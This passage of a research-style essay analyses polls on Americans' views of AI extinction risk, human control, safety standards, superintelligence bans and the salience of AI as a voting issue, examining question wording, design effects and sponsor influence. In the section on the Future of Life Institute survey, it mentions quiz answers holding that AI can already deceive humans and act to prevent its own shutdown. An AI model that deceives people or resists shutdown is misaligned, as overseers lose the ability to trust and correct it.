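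A Politico poll in September 2026 measured perceived risk instead. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent considered it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The majority in the headline combines all three groups, which total 63 percent. Counting only the first two as seriously worried gives 37 percent.

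### Quinnipiac, September 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38 percent of them very and 35 percent somewhat. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac's interviewers dial landlines and mobile phones at random, which gives them a probability sample.

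If everyone who was concerned wants humanity to survive, endorsement is at least 73 percent. Nobody asked the unconcerned quarter whether they also want to prevent AI from wiping out humanity, but if nine in ten of them do, endorsement is more than 95 percent.

The pollsters then asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent said humans and 33 percent said the agents, while 12 percent gave no opinion and 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm. Franzen, who fears oppressors with AI more than AI itself, would be in the majority.

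More than a third of Americans may fear autonomous AI, because a question that makes people choose one worry doesn't show who has both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own. Across Quinnipiac's two questions, 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 33 percent chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40 percent were concerned about survival without choosing the agents. Some of these people may expect a human to cause the catastrophe with AI's help, for example by designing a virus. The extinction statement covers that case too, because it doesn't specify whether the AI or its user wants people dead. Others may find fraud and surveillance more pressing.

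Quinnipiac also asked whether it is important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 91 percent said it was, including 74 percent who said it was very important. "Guardrails" could mean anything from limits on chatbots for children to a ban on superintelligence. When asked more specifically whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86 percent were in favour and 9 percent were against. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that in the same poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 percent did the reverse.

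Fear of extinction cannot explain all of the support for the standards. Since 86 percent of adults favoured them and 25 percent were unconcerned about survival, at least 11 percent belong to both groups, which is more than two fifths of the unconcerned. One of their reasons may be distrust, as 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A campaigner who cites the 86 percent as evidence of agreement about extinction is therefore counting some people who support the standards for other reasons.

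Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for what US companies should do about the pace of AI development. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down, leaving at most 23 percent for the other two options combined. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had found a similar preference a year earlier, when nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The two options that Quinnipiac's respondents preferred would lead to very different laws, as only one would halt development.

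### Human control as a government priority

The widest wording of the goal was that humanity should keep the ability to steer its own future. Its closest counterpart is a poll question from the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. They interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the US government keep AI under human control.

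Respondents rated some items on the list as more important than others. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, reports that protecting workers scored about as high as human control. Most adults also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Human control led innovation by about 30 points among the same people, so its high score doesn't just reflect a habit of calling things important.

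"Human control" can mean several things, however. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". For a driver, human control might mean a person behind the wheel. A civil servant may think of the right to appeal an automated decision, and somebody at MIRI may think of a superintelligence that no one can switch off. All three can give the same answer, although only the last is certainly thinking about disempowerment.

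A harder test is whether people want humans in charge even where AI makes better decisions. Quinnipiac tried a small version of this test in March 2026, in an earlier release also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. In that case, 3 percent would rely on the AI alone, 14 percent would rely on the human alone, and 81 percent would want both.

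The last option lets people avoid saying who should decide when the doctor and the AI disagree, for example when the doctor sees a tumour and the AI does not. The 81 percent may be divided on that. Some respondents may also have rejected the question's premise. In the same poll, only 21 percent thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, and Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes the wish for a second opinion to this lack of trust. If he is right, the preference could weaken as people come to trust AI more, whereas a preference for human authority itself would persist even if AI improved.

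Four in five people would also be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and schedules, while 15 percent would be willing. This is consistent with wanting to prevent human disempowerment, but people could also refuse an AI boss without having a view on who should govern humanity. They could, for example, dislike being managed by software that can't tell when someone is having a bad day.

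### Agreement between the parties

Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call human control extremely or very important. They also agreed on protecting workers and promoting innovation, but differed on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they are concerned about AI than in whether they are concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March about AI in general, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

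The parties differ more on pace. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. This fits with both parties sharing the goal but disagreeing about the means, although people can also find the pace too fast because of jobs or electricity bills. Neither party seems to have a clear advantage in public trust on the issue. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither.

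Knowing more about AI does not seem to reduce concern either. In March, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. However, respondents rated their own knowledge, and the question covered every kind of harm from AI.

### One public, many figures

A Fox News poll in May 2026 also found that 77 percent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

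| Type of question | What people said | Date | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Extinction from AI should be a global priority (adults) | June 2023 | 59% | Rethink Priorities |
| Agreement | The same sentence (voters) | July 2023 | 70% | Kestin and Soares |
| Concern | Future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Concern | Very concerned about this | September 2026 | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
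| Forced choice | Autonomous AI agents worry me more than people misusing AI | September 2026 | 33% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Likelihood | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| Likelihood | AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | September 2026 | 17% | The Express Tribune |
| Government action | Addressing AI regulation is extremely or very urgent (voters) | May 2026 | 77% | Balara |
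| Government action | Keeping AI under human control is extremely or very important | September 2026 | about 80% | Labow |
| A specific measure | Companies should meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI | September 2026 | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The September results alone range from 17 to 86 percent without contradicting one another. A woman might see a moderate risk, be somewhat concerned, worry more about terrorists than about rogue agents, and want independent inspections. She would count towards the 73, 80 and 86 percent, but not towards the 17, 33 or 38 percent.

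The figures are highest when people are asked what should happen and lowest when they are asked to make a confident prediction or rank threats. Endorsement is a view about what should happen, so the figure for human control is a better guide to it than the predictions. It would be better still if the question left out the government and specified that the loss of control would be permanent.

### The warnings of September 2026

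The autumn polls followed an unusual run of news, which SmarterArticles lists in order. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Evan Hubinger replied with his own estimate of the extinction risk. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace of development, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed. Politico's pollsters began their interviews on 13 September, and Quinnipiac mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" in its release.

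SmarterArticles concludes that the warnings shifted public opinion, citing the 63 percent in the Politico poll who saw at least a moderate risk. That is ten points above the 53 percent in the Yahoo survey of October 2025, but the Politico question was easier to say yes to, because someone can see a moderate risk of an event and still think it unlikely. The rise may be real, or may come entirely from the wording.

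Repeating the same question is a better way to look for a change in opinion. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Date | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Most of the change came before the warnings, and the figures barely moved afterwards. Between the first two polls, the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good fell by four, so more undecided people than optimists seem to have turned against AI.

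Answers to questions about pace were about as steady. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 65 percent at the end of May, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September. The organisations recruit their samples and word the question differently, which could have hidden small changes in opinion, but a large shift in September would probably have shown.

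Opinion among Republicans may have shifted. In YouGov's poll, 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. Four months later, the gap in AP-NORC's poll was 22 points. Between the polls, Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and party supporters often take cues from their leaders. Two polls by different organisations are weak evidence of such an effect, and no comparable gap appeared on human control.

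SmarterArticles reports that the share of Americans telling Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by mid-2026. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

None of these series includes a question about extinction, so the warnings could have raised that fear without changing general attitudes to AI. Quinnipiac asked about human survival in September but not in March. In March, 80 percent of respondents were concerned about AI in general, including 38 percent who were very concerned. In September, 38 percent were very concerned about human survival. The match may be a coincidence, or many respondents may have expressed the same general unease about AI whichever danger the interviewer named.

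### Outside the United States

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even unanimous American support for the goal would not show that humanity endorses it. De Sio and Franklin's figures for redistribution are a reason not to assume that one country's views resemble another's.

The best evidence from China comes from Coleman and colleagues, whose small Chinese sample judged human extinction much as their American samples did. This is some reason to expect that people in both countries would want to prevent extinction from AI. But the question was not specific to AI and did not cover disempowerment, which Chinese people might see differently because they have less say over their government.

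SmarterArticles mentions that surveys in Britain repeatedly find majorities in favour of hard limits on superhuman AI. Those limits are a means to the goal, and people may support them, like the safety standards Quinnipiac asked about, for reasons unrelated to extinction. The experiment on salience by Battiston and colleagues can't settle whether people in the European Union share the goal. The largest gap in this evidence is what people in lower-income countries such as Nigeria or Bangladesh want.

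Some of the American questions would not work as well in other countries. "Staying at the forefront of AI innovation" describes a real choice for the United States, but hardly for Bangladesh, whose government cannot slow the leading companies down by itself. The question of whether one's own government should keep AI under human control also means something different where the AI comes from abroad. A Nigerian might want humans to remain in control and still reject a proposal that left control with the American and Chinese governments and a few companies in California.

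Sampling is harder too. Rethink Priorities notes that about 7 percent of US adults never use the internet, and that leaving them out would skew an online poll much only if their answers were dramatically different. Suppose 80 percent of a country's internet users endorse the goal. If 7 percent of adults are offline, the true figure must lie between about 74 and 81 percent. If half the adults are offline, it can lie anywhere between 40 and 90 percent. Pollsters there would have to interview people face to face or by telephone to find out whether nearly everyone shares the goal.

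## Checking whether a poll result means what it seems to

A pollster can reach the right people and still publish a misleading number. Readers who see a striking percentage can ask who answered and how the pollster found them, who paid for the poll, what respondents read before the question, how the question was worded, which answers they could choose from, how the pollster combined those answers, and whether the same people would answer the same way a few months later.

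### Who answered, and what the margin of error leaves out

Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports a poll in which 46 percent of 1,787 readers said that AI development must stop now. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points, but it doesn't apply here because the respondents weren't randomly sampled. They were reading about AI escaping human control and cared enough to vote, and nobody knows how they differ from everyone else.

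Pollsters who sample at random need a list to draw from. Fox News (2026) uses a national list of registered voters. Its pollsters reach about three quarters of their respondents by telephone and the rest by text message, and those reached by text answer online. An online survey that recruits by text can therefore use a random sample if the phone numbers come from a list like this one.

Weighting widens the margin even for a random sample, and statisticians measure this loss of precision by the design effect. It is the factor by which the variance of a result exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 US adults from a probability panel in June and July 2026. For an even split, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, the margin of error is

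1.96 × √(1.67 × 0.25 / 1320) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. Without the design effect it would be 2.7 points. The 1,320 answers carry about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample.

Bryson Gillette, the firm that conducted the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults, reports a smaller margin of error, 2.2 points, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). That is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2000), the figure for a simple random sample with no design effect, although the firm weighted its sample. The same is true of Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group. CBS News (2026) and Yahoo/YouGov (2025) report wider margins for samples of similar size. The last column of the table shows the design effect that each reported margin implies.

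| Survey | Sample | Margin by the simple formula | Reported margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
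| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

If weighting reduced precision as much in the Future of Life Institute's survey as in Annenberg's, the true margin of error is about 2.8 points. The extra 0.6 points hardly matter to any argument about AI. But the margin covers only random sampling error, and the other checks can reveal errors many times larger.

### Who paid, and what respondents read first

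A sponsor with a cause can shape a poll's results without inventing them, by choosing the questions. Demand Progress asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by" developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users, and 63 percent said yes. It also asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, without mentioning the drawbacks this might have.

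That is a reason to read the questionnaire, but not enough to throw out the result. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no campaign to promote, found 86 percent support for compulsory safety standards. The Future of Life Institute's survey found lower support, 73 percent, for heavily regulated development, though the questions differ.

Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters from Russia. Just over a third said yes when this question came first, but nearly three quarters did when they had first been asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, presumably because refusing then seemed unfair. Similarly, pollsters may find more concern about extinction if they first ask about lost jobs and fake videos.

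People are harder to sway once they have made up their minds. Yahoo/YouGov asked a random half of their sample whether they approved of demolishing the East Wing of the White House. The other half saw the same question with a quotation from President Trump promising that the building would be "more beautiful than ever". Approval was 26 percent in both halves, and disapproval was 57 percent without the quotation and 59 percent with it. With about 885 people in each half, the test could have missed a shift of up to six points, but not a big one. But only 4 percent of the sample had no opinion of Trump's performance as president, and far more people are likely to be undecided about superintelligence.

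### The exact wording

In the early summer of 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed, and YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Four months later, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival. The two results are compatible, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent should reject the statement that everyone will die but still has good reason to be concerned.

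Small differences in how strongly a question is worded can also affect the result. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37 percent were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's figure, eighteen months later, was almost twice as high. Some of the increase may be real, but Quinnipiac's phrase "potentially threaten" is also much weaker than YouGov's "cause the end".

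Other questions combine two proposals. Common Dreams reports that more than two thirds of US voters agreed with a plan in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. A voter who wanted the pause but not the ban had to accept or reject both, so the result doesn't show how many voters support each proposal.

Questions that ask whether people agree with a statement have a further weakness. Some people tend to agree whatever the statement says, out of politeness or to finish sooner, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In YouGov's poll, majorities agreed with four other statements, two from the heads of AI companies and two from Pope Leo XIV. 83 percent agreed that AI does not know what love or responsibility mean, and 65 percent that it will open up ways of doing things that we cannot yet imagine. A thoughtful person could accept all four, so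 these majorities alone are little evidence of acquiescence. 22 percent agreed with the fifth statement, about everyone dying, so at most 22 percent of the sample agreed with everything.

The Future of Life Institute's survey contains better evidence of acquiescence. Bryson Gillette asked people to rate several approaches to developing advanced AI, one at a time. An immediate pause until safety is proven was supported by 64 percent, and even more people supported regulating AI like software. At least 28 percent of adults must therefore have supported both, although the policies are very different. Some of these people may have thought that either would improve on the present situation. But among the respondents who knew least about AI, 39 percent supported unrestricted development, even though the group's two favourite approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Some of them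 seem to have agreed with each approach regardless of what it was.

The extinction statement is open to the same objection. In June 2023, 59 percent of adults agreed with the statement. Suppose that one in ten would have agreed with anything. The other 49 points would then come from the remaining 90 percent of adults, so support among people who considered the statement on its merits would be 54 percent, which is still a majority but further from a consensus.

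Pollsters can avoid acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever statement is presented, by making people choose between two opposed statements. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Nine percent preferred speed and 11 percent were unsure, which leaves about 80 percent for the rules. Acquiescence can't explain that result, because there was no single statement to agree with.

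### The answers on offer

The result of a forced-choice question depends on the alternative offered. In tests reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for banning a local data centre was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre without safeguards, but 38 percent when the alternative was one with safeguards.

The order of the options also affects the result. People who read a list on a screen tend to favour the first answers, and people who hear it over the telephone tend to favour the last. For some questions, AP-NORC (2025) therefore gives half the sample the options in reverse order. This spreads the distortion evenly across the options but doesn't remove it. If 6 percent of people always pick the first of two options, each option gains three points, so neither gains an advantage.

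Offering a "not sure" option affects some poll figures more than others. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace about right, 2 percent thought it too slow and 16 percent were not sure. In AP-NORC's September poll, Fortune reports, 64 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow, which leaves about 1 percent for everyone else. The share who said too fast barely differed. But a company could use the 2 and 8 percent figures to claim that impatience with slow progress had quadrupled, when most or all of the increase may come from the missing "not sure" option.

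Some of the people who choose "not sure" would give an answer if they had to. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because people make them up on the spot. In the spring of 2026, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and 33 percent said they were not sure, including 42 percent of those who had not used AI in the past month. Fox News put a similar question to voters in December 2025, with more institutions to choose from. In that poll, 89 percent chose the AI industry, the states, Congress or the president, so at most 11 percent gave no opinion. Voters are better informed than other adults, but probably not by enough to explain the gap, so many of them seem to have picked an institution because the pollster wanted one.

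### Combining answers, and asking again

Pollsters can also change a result after the interviews are over by regrouping respondents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published its spring survey twice. In the first report, *AI Topline* (2026), 72 percent of independents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the later report, the figure for the same question and interviews is 61 percent. The centre had sorted people into parties differently, which raised the number of independents from 115 to 162, partly by including people who had not named a party. Both reports give 65 percent for the public as a whole. Nobody did anything wrong, but independents seem close to Democrats in the first report and about midway between the parties in the second.

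A pollster can check whether people hold opinions or improvise them by asking the same people the same question twice. Annenberg did this with 1,241 adults, about four months apart, and calculated the correlation between their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the first answers predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't predict them at all.

| Question | Correlation |
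|---|---|
| How often people use AI | 0.66 |
| What impact they expect AI to have on the country | 0.64 |
| How much they have heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Whether they support new data centres in their area | 0.55 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, correlations of this size mean that about seven in ten people fall on the same side of the middle both times, compared with five in ten if everyone guessed. So most people are not inventing their answers, but many answers change from one time to the next.

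Some of this movement is real. People's use of AI and their opinions can both change in four months. Opposition to local data centres, for example, rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two surveys. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact went from 42 to 39 percent, which is within the margin of error, even though many individuals had changed their answers. Those changes must have largely cancelled out, so a national percentage can stay the same from poll to poll while many people's answers do not.

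The correlation for expected impact covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people. The rest were presumably unsure at least once, and leaving them out makes opinion look more stable than it is. Annenberg did not test any question about extinction, superintelligence or human control. These topics are further from everyday life than data centres, so answers about them may well be less stable.

### The claim that 64 percent of Americans oppose building superintelligence

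The most repeated figure about public opinion on superintelligence shows why the checks are useful. It comes from a poll of 2,000 adults that Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, released the results that October together with a public statement calling for the prohibition.

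The firm contacted people by text message and through a panel, and says it selected all of them at random. It doesn't name the panel or explain where the phone numbers came from. If the panel members had signed themselves up, choosing among them at random would still produce a sample of volunteers.

The survey measured what people thought about superhuman AI, its term for superintelligence, after a short briefing. Respondents first read a description of the technology, with examples of its abilities such as making scientific discoveries beyond the reach of human researchers and planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations". They also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The description ended with one sentence on proponents, who expected "enormous benefits", and one on critics, who warned of "extreme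 risks". This is fairly balanced, though the prospect of a sudden leap may have alarmed people who had never heard of it. If the firm's report follows the order of the questionnaire, respondents had also rated a list of benefits and a list of risks, including extinction, before they gave their overall view.

One of these ratings could easily mislead a reader about whether people share the goal of preventing extinction. Two thirds of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23 percent called it a bad reason. It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans don't mind extinction. Some probably thought the danger too remote to count. Others may have misread "bad reason not to develop" and meant only that extinction is bad.

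Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives separate shares for the first two answers to the overall question, and discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

| View of superhuman AI | Share | Label in the firm's report |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | Not bought in |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% | Not bought in |
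| Intermediate views | 16% | Ambiguous |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% | Bought in |

The 64 percent is the sum of the first two rows. Since nobody has yet confirmed that superhuman AI would be safe, everyone in this group would oppose developing it now, but more than half of them would let development go ahead if it were confirmed safe. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who want to build more capable AI while keeping humans in control, could have chosen the second answer. It also matters who confirms the safety, since a company might accept its own tests while MIRI would probably reject them.

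The design effect changes little here. With Annenberg's value, the margin of error on the 64 percent is 2.7 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to have made a minority look like a majority.

Opposition also varied with what people knew. Bryson Gillette asked what AI can already do and grouped respondents by how many of 16 answers they got right. Among high scorers, 72 percent were "not bought in", compared with 64 percent of middle scorers and 49 percent of low scorers. The gap is too wide to be chance, and the Future of Life Institute writes that people with more knowledge "demand tighter safeguards". But two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe these things have reason to be cautious, so the scoring itself produces part of the link between knowledge and caution. Careless respondents would also widen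 the gap, because someone who clicks at random gets a low score and spreads their answers across all the options.

When respondents rated their own knowledge, the pattern reversed. Among people who were "bought in", 36 percent claimed advanced or expert knowledge, while 55 percent of those who were not said they knew nothing about AI or only the basics. Depending on which measure of knowledge they use, a campaigner can truthfully say that those who know most about AI are the most opposed to superintelligence, and an AI company lobbyist can truthfully say the opposite.

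The figure changed as people repeated it. The full headline of the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), states that a poll shows Americans "don't want" superintelligence, but only 30 percent hold that view without qualification. The release also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He evidently subtracted the 5 percent who wanted development as quickly as possible from 100. The remaining 95 percent includes the undecided and about 11 percent who would leave superintelligence to normal business.

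In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz took the 64 percent as agreement with the institute's statement. But the statement would keep the prohibition in place until there was both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", while the survey answer people chose mentioned only safety and control. Fortune (2025) reported that 64 percent opposed superintelligence until it was provably safe, which wrongly attributed a condition to the 30 percent who had said "never".

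The survey supports the conclusion that about two thirds of American adults, after being given a short description, did not want superhuman AI built until someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. This result is striking, and campaigners could cite it as it stands.

### Findings that survive a change of pollster

Several poll results about AI stay similar when sponsors, wordings and panels change. If a pollster could get any answer by choosing the right words, we would expect those results to vary widely.

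Unease about the pace of AI is the most consistent finding. It stood at 63 to 65 percent in Pew's and AP-NORC's probability panels and in YouGov's opt-in panel. YouGov got 71 percent with a similar question in early May 2026, so wording or chance can add several points, but neither has brought the share close to half.

Dissatisfaction with the government's record on AI is about as robust. Annenberg found that 65 percent of adults in spring 2026 and 68 percent that summer thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the summer poll, 58 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats held this view. In April 2025, 69 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said the government was not doing enough.

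When pollsters ask people to choose between safety and speed, safety wins by a wide margin, as it did in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls. Fox News made speed more attractive by mentioning the need to stay ahead of countries like China, but 8 in 10 voters still favoured careful development, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement. In the summer of 2025, University of Maryland researchers presented 1,202 adults with the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Many were receptive to it, but majorities in both parties went on to favour all five proposals for regulating AI that the researchers took from Congress. Their support is therefore probably not an artefact of one-sided wording.

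Support for stopping is far less consistent. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI when they rated it on its own. A year later, when Quinnipiac also offered milder options, only 30 percent chose stopping. CBS News also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Evidently, many people who would accept a pause over the present course would rather have something milder.

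Fewer surveys have tested opposition to superintelligence itself. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports a 2023 survey in which 63 percent of voters agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16 percent disagreed and 21 percent didn't know. The match with the later 64 percent means less than it seems to, because the earlier question asked whether people agreed with a single statement and made no exception for AI that had proved safe. The Future of Life Institute has itself called for more studies by independent researchers. A good study would describe superintelligence to only half the sample and question the same people again some months later.

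## Measuring how much the goal matters to people

A voter who wants humanity to survive AI also wants affordable rent, a good hospital and safe streets, but has a single vote. How a candidate handles AI will affect that vote only if the issue has enough salience, meaning that it ranks high among the voter's concerns.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 voters endorse the goal, but only 60 rank AI among their top two issues. A candidate who ignores AI could lose little more than those 60 votes, and fewer if some of the 60 dislike the opponent for other reasons. If both candidates promise to keep humanity safe, even these voters have little reason to switch unless they think one side is more competent, and many Americans seem not to. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 22 percent of adults agreed with the Democrats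 on AI policy, 23 percent with the Republicans and 51 percent with neither. On each of the survey's eleven other issues, at most 33 percent agreed with neither party.

Low salience also affects who makes policy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that officials and organised interests decide an issue when the public pays little attention to it. They expect the technology lobby to do well under those conditions. The paper comes mainly from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk.

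### Asking without a list

Open-ended survey questions show what is already on people's minds because they offer no answers to choose from. In July 2026, Pew asked people which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates talk about. Among registered voters, 29 percent named an economic issue, 9 percent government ethics and reform, 7 percent immigration and 5 percent healthcare. AI fell below the 4 percent minimum for inclusion in the published table.

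This is a severe test because each person gives only one answer, so an issue that every voter ranked second would not appear at all. Healthcare got 5 percent, but that doesn't mean the other 95 percent of Americans are indifferent to it.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. An estimated 72 percent worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. The researchers chose this question because "concern" is ambiguous. People who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. The 73 percent in Quinnipiac's poll could include all three kinds of people. But Rethink Priorities did not ask how much the same people worried about money or illness, so the 72 percent doesn't show whether they worried less about AI than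 about other things. The figure is also more than three years old.

### Ranking AI against other issues

A poll by the magazine The Argument suggests that many voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction but don't treat it as a priority. The pollsters surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high.

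Only about 2 percent of voters (27 minus 25) therefore both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, between 5 and 6 percent (4 divided by 73) put AI in their top two. So people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely to make it a priority than people who did not. Because of rounding, the true figure for the first group could be up to about twice that for the second, but it would still be under 10 percent.

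However, saying that the 25 percent "don't care" is too strong. A voter could rank AI third out of twenty issues and still be in that group. Others may think that politicians can't do anything about extinction, or that it is decades away and problems like paying rent are more urgent. Some may have made up their answer on the spot, and a belief formed that way would have little effect on their priorities.

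Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI salient. Voters can't punish anybody after humanity is extinct or permanently disempowered, so a similar backlash over AI would have to follow a smaller disaster.

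AI ranked much higher in an international survey by Public First, a British research firm. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the survey covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries.

The gap between a third and 6 percent may largely reflect how the questions were asked. If people choose two issues from a list of twenty, the average issue is chosen by 10 percent of them. If they choose five from a list of fifteen, the average is 33 percent. The ranking of the issues is therefore more informative than the percentages, but it also depends on the question. Immigration ranked above AI in Pew's open question, which was about the current campaign. Public First asked about the next five years, which favours problems that people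 expect to grow.

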